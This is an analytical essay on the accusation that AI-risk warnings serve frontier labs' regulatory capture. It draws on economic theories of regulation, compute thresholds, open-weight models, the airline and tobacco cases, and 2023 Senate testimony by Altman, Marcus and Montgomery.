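# The claim that AI risk warnings serve the leading labs' regulatory capture

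## What the accusation claims and the terms it uses

The capture argument about artificial intelligence (AI) is that warnings of catastrophic AI risk serve the companies that build the most capable models, because the rules they call for would keep competitors out. On 14 October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, wrote that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (2025).

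Open-source developers, venture investors and some researchers had made the same argument since 2023. It resurfaced in September 2026, when the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI said their best models were dangerous enough to need regulation and independent testing before release. Analysts and former government evaluators quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) thought the two companies wanted public favour and a chance to set the terms of their own oversight, shortly before both hoped to list on the stock market. Sacks dismissed the calls for a slowdown as the work of a "Doomer Industrial Complex", a phrase that could cover campaigners as well as companies.

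### Three claims in one

The accusation bundles together three claims that people tend to assert or deny as a block.

The effect claim is that licences and compute thresholds (legal duties that begin once a developer uses a certain amount of computing power) would entrench the frontier labs against competitors, whether or not anyone intended it. Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that dominant technology firms promote standards that mirror their own internal practices, which competitors with fewer resources then struggle to meet. His example is California's 2018 consumer privacy act. Large firms could absorb its compliance costs more easily than small ones, and he says this required no bad faith from anyone.

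The motive claim is about the labs' reasons: they voice risk in order to get such rules. Sacks's word "strategy" belongs here.

The association claim is that independent advocates, who warn of AI risk but don't work for a frontier lab, are instruments of the labs, knowingly or not. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, puts forward the "not knowingly" version. It grants that many safety advocates are sincere and casts them as the "Baptists" in Bruce Yandle's theory of "bootleggers and Baptists", in which moral campaigners support the same rule as firms that would profit from it, but for different reasons.

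This unknowing version is easy to confuse with the effect claim. If an advocate counts as an instrument merely because a lab would gain from the rule she favours, the association claim only restates the effect claim about a particular person. It adds something only if the labs have shaped what she says or how widely she is heard, through money, jobs, access or the choice of topics.

An invented case shows that the effect, motive and association claims can be true or false independently of one another. Suppose a legislature considers a bill that would make every developer of a large model pay for a $10 million safety audit before release. A lab's founder who has feared AI for twenty years campaigns for the bill out of fear alone. The audit may still bankrupt a start-up with $15 million in the bank, so the effect claim is true even though the motive claim is false. If the founder instead wants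 only to hurt competitors, but the competitors that matter are Google and Meta, which would hardly notice the fee, the motive claim is true and the effect claim is false. In either case, the association claim would be false of a professor who testifies for the audit but has never taken a lab's money or advice. It would be true of a campaign group that depends on the founder's donations and clears its press releases with the lab, even if the bill died in committee.

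Only evidence about the model and its likely uses can help establish whether it could help a terrorist make a pathogen, and these variations provide none. Similarly, a locksmith profits when people fear burglary, but that doesn't affect how many burglaries occur.

A speaker's motive does matter to a listener who cannot check the facts and has to go by the speaker's word. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows how much:

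odds of danger after the warning = odds before it × P(warning, if the danger is real) ÷ P(warning, if it is not)

If a lab would profit from alarm and would sound it whether or not the danger is real, the two probabilities are equal and the fraction is 1. A listener who put the danger at one in ten before the warning should still put it at one in ten afterwards. So proof of a bad motive can cancel a warning as evidence, but it cannot push the estimate below its starting point without some reason to think that labs warn more often when there is no danger. The same calculation applies to the accusers. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, question the sincerity of capture charges from companies with their own stake in the rules.

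People hold these views in different combinations. *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (Noah, 2026) calls President Trump a fool for denying that AI needs regulation, and also warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Sacks makes the capture charge and also thinks the fears are overblown, saying in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, "I think this is becoming a panic." The capture charge does not support the view that the fears are overblown, which needs its own support.

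### Capture and rent-seeking

Regulatory capture has a broad and a narrow sense, and the economist Ernesto Dal Bó's 2006 definition, which Dickinson quotes, covers both. Broadly, it is the process by which special interests affect any kind of state intervention, such as a statute, subsidy, tariff or agency ruling. In the narrow sense, regulated monopolies come to manipulate the agencies that are supposed to control them. The standard American example of the narrow sense is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which decided which airlines could fly which routes. The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), which applies the idea to AI, notes that the board never approved a new trunk carrier in 40 years.

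Regulatory capture in the narrow sense requires a regulator. When Sacks made his charge, the United States had no agency that licensed AI models; the closest equivalent was a federal centre to which labs voluntarily submitted models for testing. Without such an agency, a company that lobbies a legislature is trying to get a favourable law written. Economists have an older term for this, rent-seeking, which means spending effort to gain income through government favour instead of through better products. Many writers ignore the distinction. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats the two terms as names for one process, and adds that the process need not be corrupt.

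The two are still worth distinguishing, because one can lead to the other. In Dickinson's account of the California privacy act, lobbyists first helped to soften the text while legislators hurried it through. Once the state had set up a privacy agency, the large firms commented on its draft rules, paid for white papers and hired former officials to run their compliance departments. A critic of AI licensing can therefore concede that no regulator exists to capture today and still worry about the one that a licensing law would create.

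Wei and colleagues observe that most commentators on AI use "capture" to mean established firms backing strict rules to block newcomers, the model that the economist George Stigler set out in 1971. Current scholarship also applies the term to firms getting rules weakened or stopped. Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 policy experts, who worried mainly about this second kind of capture, which would leave AI with weak regulation or none. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, a study that uses a similarly wide definition, reports 249 instances of capture patterns in 100 articles published around the negotiation of the EU's AI Act and three international AI summits. That count is little evidence for or against the capture argument, which concerns only strict rules. Critics can accuse a lab of capture for supporting a bill or for fighting it, and each accusation needs its own evidence.

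How much must an accuser prove? Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a demanding standard. In their definition, regulation has to move repeatedly away from the public interest and towards the industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". That an industry gains from a rule is not enough, since the gain could come from coincidence, from error, or as a by-product of a rule that serves the public well. They ask for three things:

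- an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could overturn
- a shift of policy away from that interest and towards the industry's
- deliberate action by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused a good part of the shift

They admit that this standard will miss some real cases, and accept the cost because they think that observers diagnose capture far too readily.

By this standard, a charge of capture requires the motive claim to hold as well as the effect claim. It also requires an account of the public interest, which depends on the size of the risk. A licence that shuts out half the market is bad policy if the danger is imaginary, but could be good policy if the danger is mass death. The R Street Institute says that safety legislation creates openings for capture whatever the true size of the risks. That seems right, but nobody can say that a particular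 rule departs from the public interest without some view of what it protects the public from.

Even if the charge of capture is proven, the right response depends on how strong the capture is. Carpenter and Moss call capture "strong" when the public would be better off with no regulation or with a completely new regime, and "weak" when industry influence reduces the benefits of regulation but leaves them positive. Weak capture is a reason to repair a rule. Critics of AI regulation often argue that a rule should be dropped because the labs shaped it, but this follows only if the capture is strong.

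### Licences, thresholds and open weights

Licensing requires a developer to get the government's permission before training or releasing certain models, much as a drug company needs approval before it sells a medicine. The main alternative is liability, which lets a developer release what it likes but makes it pay afterwards if the product does harm. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks prefers product liability to what he calls an approval regime. The choice matters to the effect claim because a newcomer must spend time and money on a licence before it has earned anything, and an official can refuse to grant one.

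A compute threshold determines which models the duties cover. Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual additions and multiplications a computer performs during training. A common rule of thumb estimates the total as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (the word fragments in the training text). For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just below the 10²⁵ threshold that some proposals use.

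A threshold appears to protect small companies, since they fall below it, but how long that protection lasts is disputed. In October 2026 Sacks attacked a draft federal bill with a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, which he said Anthropic had written. The bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", he wrote in a post that 24/7 Wall St. reproduced in *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Ten thousand chips that each do 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second reach 10²⁵ in about 29 days, and as chips get faster and cheaper, more companies can afford such a run. A fixed threshold that covers a handful of giants in one year may therefore cover ordinary start-ups some years later. Legislators can raise the threshold or let an agency raise it, but the labs would then have a reason to lobby whoever sets it.

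Open-weight models raise a different difficulty. A model's weights are its trained parameters, and anyone with a copy of the file that stores them and enough computing power can run the model. Most frontier labs keep this file on their own machines and have customers send requests over the internet, so the lab can watch for misuse, refuse a request, close an account or withdraw the model. A developer who publishes the weights gives up these controls. Deleting the original file does not remove the copies. The developer can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it, and a user can train the model further until it no longer refuses dangerous requests. A licence may forbid certain uses, and a court may punish someone who breaks it, but neither stops the software from running.

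Sacks sees this as an advantage. In *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026), he points to two American companies, Thinking Machines and the coding start-up Cursor, that took the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and trained it further on their own data. Users can run such a model on their own infrastructure without sending anything back to China, and the original developer cannot shut it off.

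So a duty that looks neutral can affect developers very unevenly. A closed lab needs only some engineering to comply with an order to monitor users or to be able to shut a model down. A developer who has already released weights cannot comply, so for open-weight developers the rule works as a ban on release. Supporters of licensing start from the same fact and reach the opposite conclusion. They argue that if nobody can recall a dangerous model, the only time to check it is before release.

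### Which evidence bears on which claim

Evidence on the effect claim includes whom a rule covers, what compliance costs, how that cost compares with a small developer's budget, and what happened to competition in industries that adopted similar rules. Showing that someone gains from a rule proves little, because all regulation redistributes income, and so a search for winners is virtually certain to succeed, as the economist Roger Noll pointed out in a passage Carpenter and Moss quote. It is more useful to compare the competitors that would be in the market with the rule to those that would be there without it.

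Evidence on the motive claim has to come from what the labs said and did, and when. Stigler thought one could infer a law's purpose from its effects. Carpenter and Moss reject this, and one of their cases shows why. After large textile firms met the American limits on cotton dust, they stopped asking for changes to the rule, and the economist W. Kip Viscusi concluded that they now valued it as a barrier to newcomers. But inertia, a political system that makes any change hard, or broad public support for the limits would also explain why the firms stopped asking.

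Dated statements are better evidence. Alexander (2026) notes in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, was discussing the danger of superintelligence in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he had no job in the technology industry. This is strong evidence against the idea that he invented the fear to sell a policy. It is weaker evidence against the milder suspicion that he sincerely fears AI but may still favour, among several possible rules, the one that suits his company. To test that, one has to check the lobbying record for which duties a lab asked for, which it resisted, and whether it backed rules that would hurt it more than its competitors.

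An openly stated motive doesn't prove the outcome either. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the act that had created the railways' regulator. "The part of wisdom is not to destroy the Commission, but to utilize it", he wrote. Scholars have cited the letter ever since as evidence of capture. Carpenter and Moss say that it records a prediction by one man with a stake in the matter, and doesn't show whether the commission went on to serve the railroads.

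The association claim depends on funding, employment, shareholdings and contact between advocates and labs, and on whether the advocates ever oppose what the labs want. Influence can also be indirect. Ten of the 17 experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed described ways in which industry steers research agendas or promotes particular academics, who may then sway policymakers without feeling that they work for anyone. But Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics without a company affiliation, in which more than half put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control at 10 per cent or more. This makes it hard to argue that only people funded by the labs are worried, but it doesn't show that any particular group is independent of them, which would require reading that group's financial accounts.

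A warning's usefulness to a lab is even weaker evidence. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic engineer, resigned in September 2026 with a public call to pause development. The labs used his post to advertise their own safety work, according to ABC News, but they were not promoting a pause.

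## Economic theory: how a safety rule can protect established firms

### Why an industry would want regulation

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), Stigler argued that it is normal for companies to ask for regulation, even though they usually complain about it, and that industries as a rule acquire the regulation they live under. The state can coerce people, which no company can do, and an industry can use that power to get cash, keep newcomers out, hold back substitutes for its products, and fix prices.

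Established firms often gain more from keeping newcomers out than from a cash subsidy, because a subsidy attracts new firms that take a share of it. Stigler's example is the American quota on imported oil, which cost consumers $5 billion a year or more in higher prices, although $2.5 billion in cash would have suited the industry equally well. He thought refiners preferred the quota because they would have had to share the cash with every new refinery.

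A democracy may accept this because the refiners have a great deal at stake and each motorist has very little, often too little to make learning about the quota worthwhile. ProMarket (2021) traces this step to the economist Mancur Olson, who held that small, compact groups organise more easily than large, scattered ones. The frontier labs are a compact group, but the losers from AI licensing would include Meta and large venture funds, which can organise much more easily than motorists. Stigler himself expected organised opponents to weaken, delay or block a law.

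One of Stigler's tests concerns a rule with a respectable public purpose. In the early 1930s every state limited the weight of trucks, which damaged roads and took business from the railways. Stigler found looser limits where farmers owned many trucks and where railways mostly carried freight over long distances, on which trucks competed poorly. The railways' influence was clearest in Texas and Louisiana, where a truck could carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the train. Limits were also looser where the roads were good, so they seem to have reflected a real public concern as well as the railways' interest.

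Stigler's conclusion is stronger than his evidence supports. In his analysis of when states began to license 11 occupations, from barbers to physicians, more than half of his estimates were statistically insignificant, as he acknowledged. A later essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming as the first of his article's five weaknesses. The economist Sam Peltzman holds a milder view, summarised in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), that a rule can do good on balance and still reduce competition. Proving that a drug is safe and effective costs a small innovator relatively more than a large company, and the American banking reforms of 2010 led many smaller banks to leave the business.

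### Raising rivals' costs

Stigler's refiners gained as a group, but Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, explained how one firm can gain at its competitors' expense, even from a burden it also bears. Their model has a dominant firm and a "fringe" of competitors too small to affect the price. Fringe firms produce until one more unit would cost more than it sells for, and the dominant firm serves the remaining demand. If a rule raises the fringe's costs, the fringe produces less at any given price. More customers then turn to the dominant firm, which can charge them more. Its profit rises if the price it can get for its original output increases by more than its own average cost.

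For a small change, with the dominant firm's output held constant, their condition implies:

price rise = rise in the fringe's marginal cost ÷ [1 + ε ÷ ((1 − σ) × εₛ)]

Marginal cost is the cost of one more unit, and σ is the dominant firm's market share. When the price rises by 1 per cent, demand falls by ε per cent, and the same price rise increases the fringe's supply by εₛ per cent. With invented values of 60 per cent for σ, 1 for ε and 2 for εₛ, the bracket comes to 2.25, so a rule that adds $9 to the fringe's cost per unit raises the price by $4. The dominant firm gains as long as the rule adds less than $4 to its own average cost.

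If customers are quicker to leave, with ε at 4, the price rises by only $1.50. In AI, customers could leave for a free open-weight model from a country that the rule doesn't reach. Regulated labs could then charge little more than before, however much the rule hurt their regulated competitors.

Raising rivals' costs can be profitable at once, whereas the better-known strategy of selling below cost to ruin a competitor loses money first and may never earn it back. The rival needn't go out of business for raising its costs to pay off. One of Salop and Scheffman's examples is an industry-wide wage agreement, which did more harm to small firms that relied on labour than to large firms that relied on machines. They also allow that customers can be better off, even at a higher price, if a rule makes the product more attractive. A hospital, for example, might be better off if it could buy an AI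 model that outsiders had tested.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a safety rule costs two AI companies $5 million a year each. One has annual sales of $10 billion and the other $50 million, so the rule costs them 0.05 per cent and 10 per cent of their sales respectively. If both made a profit of 20 per cent of sales before the rule, it cuts the larger company's profit by 0.25 per cent and the smaller company's by half.

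A yearly audit doesn't raise the cost of answering one more customer's request, so marginal cost stays the same and companies that remain in business have no new reason to raise prices. The large company therefore gains only if competitors leave or never enter, a possibility that Salop and Scheffman also describe. If half of each extra dollar of sales is profit, the large company needs to gain $10 million of a departing competitor's sales to recover its $5 million.

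Now exempt every company with sales below $100 million. The table shows yearly profits, again with invented figures.

| Annual sales | Profit before the rule | Profit if everyone pays | Profit with the exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $2,000 million | $1,995 million | $1,995 million |
| $110 million | $22 million | $17 million | $17 million |
| $99 million | $19.8 million | $14.8 million | $19.8 million |
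| $50 million | $10 million | $5 million | $10 million |

The exemption protects the $50 million company and even gives it a slight advantage over the giant. But the company with $110 million in sales now earns less than the one with $99 million. A growing company has to reach $125 million before it earns as much as it did just below the threshold. It might stop growing or sell itself to the giant, whose existing compliance staff could take on its models at little extra cost. So the exemption moves the burden from the smallest companies to the middle-sized ones, which are closer to becoming serious competitors. Legislators can reduce this effect by adding duties in stages as a company grows.

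An exemption for small firms would be consistent with Stigler's observation that such firms have more influence in politics than in the market. Under the oil import quotas, for example, the smallest refiners received import rights equal to 11.4 per cent of their daily input, while the largest received 3.8 per cent.

The effect of an exemption also depends on what it measures. If it is based on model size, a company with $50 million in sales that trains one very large model must still pay to comply. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposes a law that covers large developers, whatever models they make. That would exempt such a company, but the law would still have to define which developers are large.

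A safety rule can still affect exempt companies that build on another company's model. For example, a firm with $50 million in sales might make software for lawyers and pay a lab $10 million a year for the model it uses. The lab's own $5 million compliance cost is too small to change that bill noticeably. But if the rule drives out middle-sized labs and the remaining ones raise prices by 20 per cent, the software firm pays another $2 million a year. The lab may also require its customers to monitor their users so that it can meet its own duties.

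Shifting the duties from the labs to these customers could burden the smaller firms and also reduce safety. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a regulator, a company that creates a general-purpose AI system and specialists that adapt it. In this model, weak standards for the specialists alone can make the final product less safe than no standards at all, while suitable standards for both the company and the specialists can improve safety and performance.

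A column in The Alpena News argues that liability is better than audits because an audit is a fixed cost, while liability grows with what a product does. This is partly right, since a small company with few customers will usually cause less harm, and people who sue tend to look for the defendant with the most money. But a single disaster that a large company would survive could bankrupt a start-up, and insurance may not be available. In the 1980s, uncertainty about liability left some American vaccine makers and day-care providers unable to afford insurance, or to get it at all.

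### Moral allies and dependent regulators

In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Yandle explained why regulated companies do better with allies than alone. Baptists want bars and liquor shops closed on Sundays because they think drinking is wrong. Bootleggers want them closed because drinkers will then buy from bootleggers. The Baptists supply a reason that politicians can give in public, and the two groups never need to meet.

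Yandle came to the idea in the 1970s, while working for the American government as a reviewer of proposed rules. He expected industry to welcome his efforts to remove costly rules, but some companies feared he would succeed. He also noticed that officials like simple, uniform rules, which are easier to enforce and leave less room for error. Officials could therefore impose a flat $5 million burden without any lobbying by the firms that gain from it.

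Yandle recalled in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* that economists had since used the idea to explain things as different as antitrust law and the North American trade agreement. An idea that fits so many laws can't show by itself what caused any one of them. But the parable does suggest a test, because the Baptist, unlike the bootlegger, would also like the police to arrest bootleggers. A lab that wanted safety rules only to protect itself from competitors would ask for requirements it already meets and resist inspections of its own offices.

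Companies can also shape a rule because officials need their knowledge. A new agency might have to choose a test of whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. If the labs have run such tests for years and the agency has not, it may ask them and adopt what they describe. A newcomer that prevents misuse in some other way would then have to pass a test designed around its competitors' products, even though nobody had taken a bribe or lied. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) lists unequal expertise among the ordinary channels of capture, along with control of the agenda and the "revolving door" through which people move between agencies and the companies they oversee.

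In 1991, the economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole modelled a related problem, in which a legislature relies on an agency to find out a company's true costs and the company can reward the agency for keeping quiet. The legislature's best response includes reducing what the company gains from a friendly agency. For AI, that would favour published criteria that any developer can meet, rather than a small number of valuable permits.

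Metcalf's *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025), which Dickinson cites, argues that AI is especially prone to capture. Dickinson's discussion of self-driving cars suggests one reason. Legislators would need to understand fast-changing sensors and real-time decision software, and they risk capture by the companies that explain the technology to them. Dean Ball, in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, agrees that officials find it hard not to defer to companies in such technical fields. But he says that technology companies have rarely lobbied for barriers against competitors in recent decades, and he worries at least as much about other industries. Doctors, lawyers and teachers could use an AI agency to protect their work from AI, for example by having it require a licensed professional to review a model's output.

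### Can good design prevent capture?

Carpenter and Moss ask accusers to prove capture, and they also think institutions can limit it. People often conclude from Stigler that capture is inevitable. Carpenter and Moss's book examines safeguards such as public advocates who argue for consumers before insurance regulators, and outside review of an agency's rules. If they are right, a legislator can use the theories above to decide where to put safeguards.

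*Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) treats capture as a reason to consider rules early, since the market may otherwise settle around a few companies with even more political influence. Capture is usually cited as a reason to wait, and acting early helps only if legislators already know enough to write a decent rule.

Ball proposes dividing the regulator's work among several private bodies, licensed by a government commission. A developer could choose one to audit it every year. In return, people harmed by a customer's misuse of the developer's models could not sue it in tort (the law of compensation for injuries) unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Developers might all choose the most lenient body. To deter this, Ball would let the commission revoke a negligent body's licence, which would end the legal protection of every developer that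 used it. He also suggests limiting how many of a body's staff may come from the industry and requiring them to sell their shares.

The threat of revocation may not be credible, because if most of the frontier labs used the same body, the commission would have to expose them all to lawsuits over one lab's misconduct. A voluntary scheme also leaves the fixed cost in place, since a start-up that couldn't afford certification would face lawsuits from which its larger competitors were protected. Ball hopes that some bodies would specialise in start-ups or open-weight models. *Both eyes open* (2023) argues that a similar market in regulators should resist capture better than a single public regulator, but does not model capture. It also warns that a captured scheme could be worse than none, because it would discourage governments from acting when they need to. Ball credits much of his idea to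 a paper by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, so a leading remedy for capture comes partly from inside a frontier lab.

### Airlines and cigarettes

American air travel between 1938 and 1978 best fits Stigler's theory. Throughout those years, the Civil Aeronautics Board controlled fares and shut out new trunk airlines. The airlines also moved away from competitive bidding for subsidised mail contracts, which Stigler read as a way to stop rivals from competing the subsidy away. The board had authority only over flights between states, and airlines that flew entirely within California or Texas charged much less on routes of similar length.

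Capture lasted for decades, but in 1978 Congress voted to end the board's control over routes and fares, against the wishes of most large airlines. Yandle attributes the change to rising fuel prices, population shifts, new aircraft and published research, and he also credits officials such as Alfred Kahn, the economist who led the board.

How far the airline case applies to AI depends on the powers an AI agency would have. The Civil Aeronautics Board could turn an airline away because it thought the market didn't need another one. Safety was the job of a separate agency, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which kept its powers after 1978 while many new airlines entered. An AI licence that depends on a published safety test looks more like an FAA certificate. An AI agency is more likely to act like the board if officials can refuse a licence on vague grounds, or if passing the test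 requires things that only the existing labs can do.

The cigarette case offers more evidence about motive. Around 2000 Philip Morris, which made Marlboro and led the American market, broke with its industry and supported regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Congress passed such a law in 2009. Leading health groups backed it, while competitors fought it and nicknamed it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act". Their criticism had some merit, because the law restricted advertising, which a new brand needs more than a famous one does. It also required FDA permission for new products but let cigarettes already on sale in early 2007 stay on the market.

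By then lawsuits had forced Philip Morris to release its internal papers. McDaniel and Malone studied them in *Understanding Philip Morris's Pursuit of US Government Regulation of Tobacco* (2005), and found that the company was preoccupied with its bad reputation, which was hurting its share price, political influence and employee morale. It hoped that regulation would make it look responsible and help it in court. Philip Morris did act out of self-interest, but McDaniel and Malone emphasise its wish for respectability rather than the plan to crush competitors that its rivals suspected. Anyone who had inferred the motive from the law's effects on competition would probably have missed this. Cigarettes were just as deadly whatever the company's motives, so health groups could reasonably support the same law.

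Comparable papers from an AI lab would have to be private and written before the lab took its public position. A memo that ranked possible rules by how badly each would hurt open-weight developers, and recommended the most harmful one, would be strong evidence for the motive claim. If the lab instead forecast that a rule would cost it more than its competitors and supported the rule anyway, that would be strong evidence against the claim. The papers might also resemble Philip Morris's and show that the lab wanted public trust or protection from lawsuits, which would be evidence of self-interest but not of a wish to shut anyone out. One employee's email would prove much less than a budget or a decision by senior executives, since large companies employ people who hold all of these views.

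## Testimony: what lab executives told Congress in 2023 and afterwards

Much of the capture argument goes back to 16 May 2023, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that powerful AI models should need a licence. Two years later he told another Senate committee that a heavy-handed approval process would be "disastrous". Public testimony is weaker evidence of motive than private papers like Philip Morris's, because witnesses know their audience. But it establishes what the executives asked for and when, and whether people outside the labs asked for the same thing.

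### What Altman proposed in May 2023

Altman testified alongside Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who had founded AI companies and often challenged the industry's claims. Senator Richard Blumenthal, the chairman, opened the hearing with a recording of software imitating his voice to read remarks written by ChatGPT (Fortune, 2023).

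In his opening statement, Altman suggested "a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for models above a certain capability level. According to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), Senator Richard Durbin couldn't recall large companies ever coming to the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them". Stigler, by contrast, thought that industries normally seek regulation. Montgomery told Durbin that IBM depended on public trust and had been calling for rules for years.

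The most specific answers came when Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three rules in plain English. He told them to assume that many members of Congress didn't understand AI, that this might not stop them from regulating it in a harmful way, and that a "berserk wing" of the AI community could kill everyone. Altman proposed:

- a new agency that would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities, and could take the licence away
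- safety tests that a model would have to pass before deployment, for example on whether it can copy itself and escape from its developer's computers
- audits by independent experts, who would check whether the model met the safety standards

The bootlegger in Yandle's parable doesn't want the police to investigate him, and Altman's proposals only partly fit that pattern. OpenAI had already spent more than six months testing GPT-4, its latest model, so compulsory tests might have cost it little extra. But Altman also asked for outside auditors and agreed with Senator Lindsey Graham that the agency should be able to put a company out of business.

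Kennedy then asked whether Altman would be qualified to administer such rules. "I love my current job," Altman replied, and offered to recommend other people. He had also just promised to send Kennedy's office a longer list of capabilities to test for. Witnesses often make such offers, and the Senate needed the expertise, but an agency could start to depend on the labs in the same way.

Senator Mazie Hirono couldn't picture how to license a technology with so many uses. Altman told her he wanted licensing for models approaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human-level ability across many fields, not for what models could do at the time. GPT-4 would therefore have stayed on the market without a licence, much as Marlboro cigarettes stayed on sale under the 2009 tobacco law. But Altman's scheme would also have exempted his small competitors' existing models,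 and OpenAI's own next models would probably have been among the first to need permission.

Altman passed up a good opportunity to frighten Congress when Blumenthal asked him for his biggest nightmare. Blumenthal had read out Altman's old remark that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, and had suggested that it might be about jobs. Altman replied that he was optimistic about jobs. He said that the industry could "cause significant harm to the world" only after Marcus pointed out that Altman had never named his worst fear. His written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023), began with the "tremendous possibilities" of safe AI.

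### A critic who agreed and a company that didn't

Marcus, who had no frontier lab to protect, told the senators that the big companies' preferred plan amounted to "Trust us" and that OpenAI had become largely beholden to Microsoft. Yet when Graham asked whether an agency should oversee these tools, Marcus answered "Absolutely".

He modeled his proposal on the FDA's review of new drugs. A developer would have to make a safety case, arguing with evidence that a product's benefits outweigh its harms, and outside scientists would examine that case before the product reached roughly 100 million people. He also wanted an agency that could recall products after release, and public money for research on making AI trustworthy.

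Marcus asked for more than Altman did in one respect. He had signed an open letter that March calling for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Under questioning from Senator Josh Hawley, he said he mainly wanted to halt deployment on a huge scale until developers had good safety cases. Altman rejected the pause. He said OpenAI wasn't yet training GPT-5 and had no plans to do so in the next six months, but that standards and audits mattered more than a pause of fixed length.

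Montgomery, speaking for IBM, a far older and larger company than OpenAI, instead asked for "precision regulation", which would set rules for particular uses of AI, such as in elections or hiring, and not for the underlying technology. When Graham asked whether there should be a new agency, she said she didn't think so, because existing regulators already had authority in their own fields. Graham found this hard to believe, given that she agreed the technology was transformative. She later told Senator Cory Booker that she could imagine the need for a specialised agency.

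| Witness | New agency? | Licences? | Main requests to Kennedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman (OpenAI) | Yes | Yes, for very capable models | Licensing agency, safety tests, independent audits |
| Marcus (New York University) | Yes | Yes, with a safety case | Review before wide release, monitoring with power to recall, safety research |
| Montgomery (IBM) | Not at first | Potentially, for some tools | Transparency about data and models, rules for the riskiest uses, impact assessments |

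These answers count against the claim that the labs invented the idea of licensing for their own benefit. Marcus supported licensing while attacking the labs, and IBM, a large established company, resisted it. The answers aren't evidence that licensing was a good idea, since the Baptists in Yandle's account are also sincere when they support rules that benefit bootleggers. As Hirono pointed out, IBM's alternative of regulating uses also had a weakness. The same model can write a harmless joke or help with election fraud, so a rule about uses may reach the developer too late.

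IBM had its own commercial reasons for its position. It sold AI to businesses and had no consumer chatbot, so a licence for general-purpose models would have helped IBM less than it helped OpenAI, if it helped OpenAI at all. Each company's position fits its interests, but that is weak evidence of motive, because people who think a technology needs careful control may choose to work at a company that agrees with them.

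### What the hearing said about capture

The senators and witnesses discussed regulatory capture at length, though later critics sometimes write as if nobody at the hearing had thought about it. Senator Peter Welch, who wanted a new agency, asked the witnesses what dangers it would pose. Altman said it might slow American companies so much that China overtook them, and might impose a burden that "a company like us could handle but a smaller one couldn't". He said the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead. Marcus agreed with all of this and added regulatory capture by name. He feared a scheme that looked like action but only kept out "the little players".

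OpenAI's chief executive stated the effect claim himself, under oath, and described the effect as something Congress should avoid. But he told Welch that small developers would still have to comply with some rules, because a smaller model could also cause great harm.

How well Altman's scheme would have protected them depends on the threshold. Senator Jon Ossoff asked him how a law should define what it covered. Altman said the easiest way was to measure the computing power used in training, with a threshold that could go up, or down as algorithms became more efficient. Lowering the threshold would keep models of the same ability covered, but it would also bring in companies with smaller and smaller budgets.

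Altman preferred a threshold based on what a model could do. When Ossoff pressed him for examples, he suggested the ability to help create new biological agents, or to persuade people and influence their behaviour or beliefs. The biological threshold might cover very few models, but the persuasion threshold could cover a great many, since any model that writes well can persuade somebody. That includes the open-source models Altman had just said he didn't want to stop. He was answering off the cuff and had asked to send a considered reply later, so it would be unfair to treat this as OpenAI's settled proposal. But his answer shows how the definition of a threshold can narrow an exemption that sounds generous.

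Altman's most helpful remark for the critics came when Booker asked about corporate concentration. Altman expected only a few companies to be able to build leading models, because training is expensive, and he saw both benefits and dangers in that. One benefit was that the government would have fewer companies to watch. He didn't ask Congress to bring about this concentration, but a regulator that finds a small industry easier to watch has a reason to keep it small. Marcus answered the same question by warning of an oligarchy whose systems could shape people's beliefs.

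Hawley, a Republican, doubted the plan. He said agencies usually end up controlled by the interests they regulate, and he would rather let people who had been harmed sue the companies. Altman seemed puzzled and asked whether people couldn't already sue, then agreed that clearer consumer protection laws would be good. Marcus didn't want to rule out lawsuits but thought they could take a decade or more. Blumenthal warned that the companies would "run circles around" an agency without enough money or scientists.

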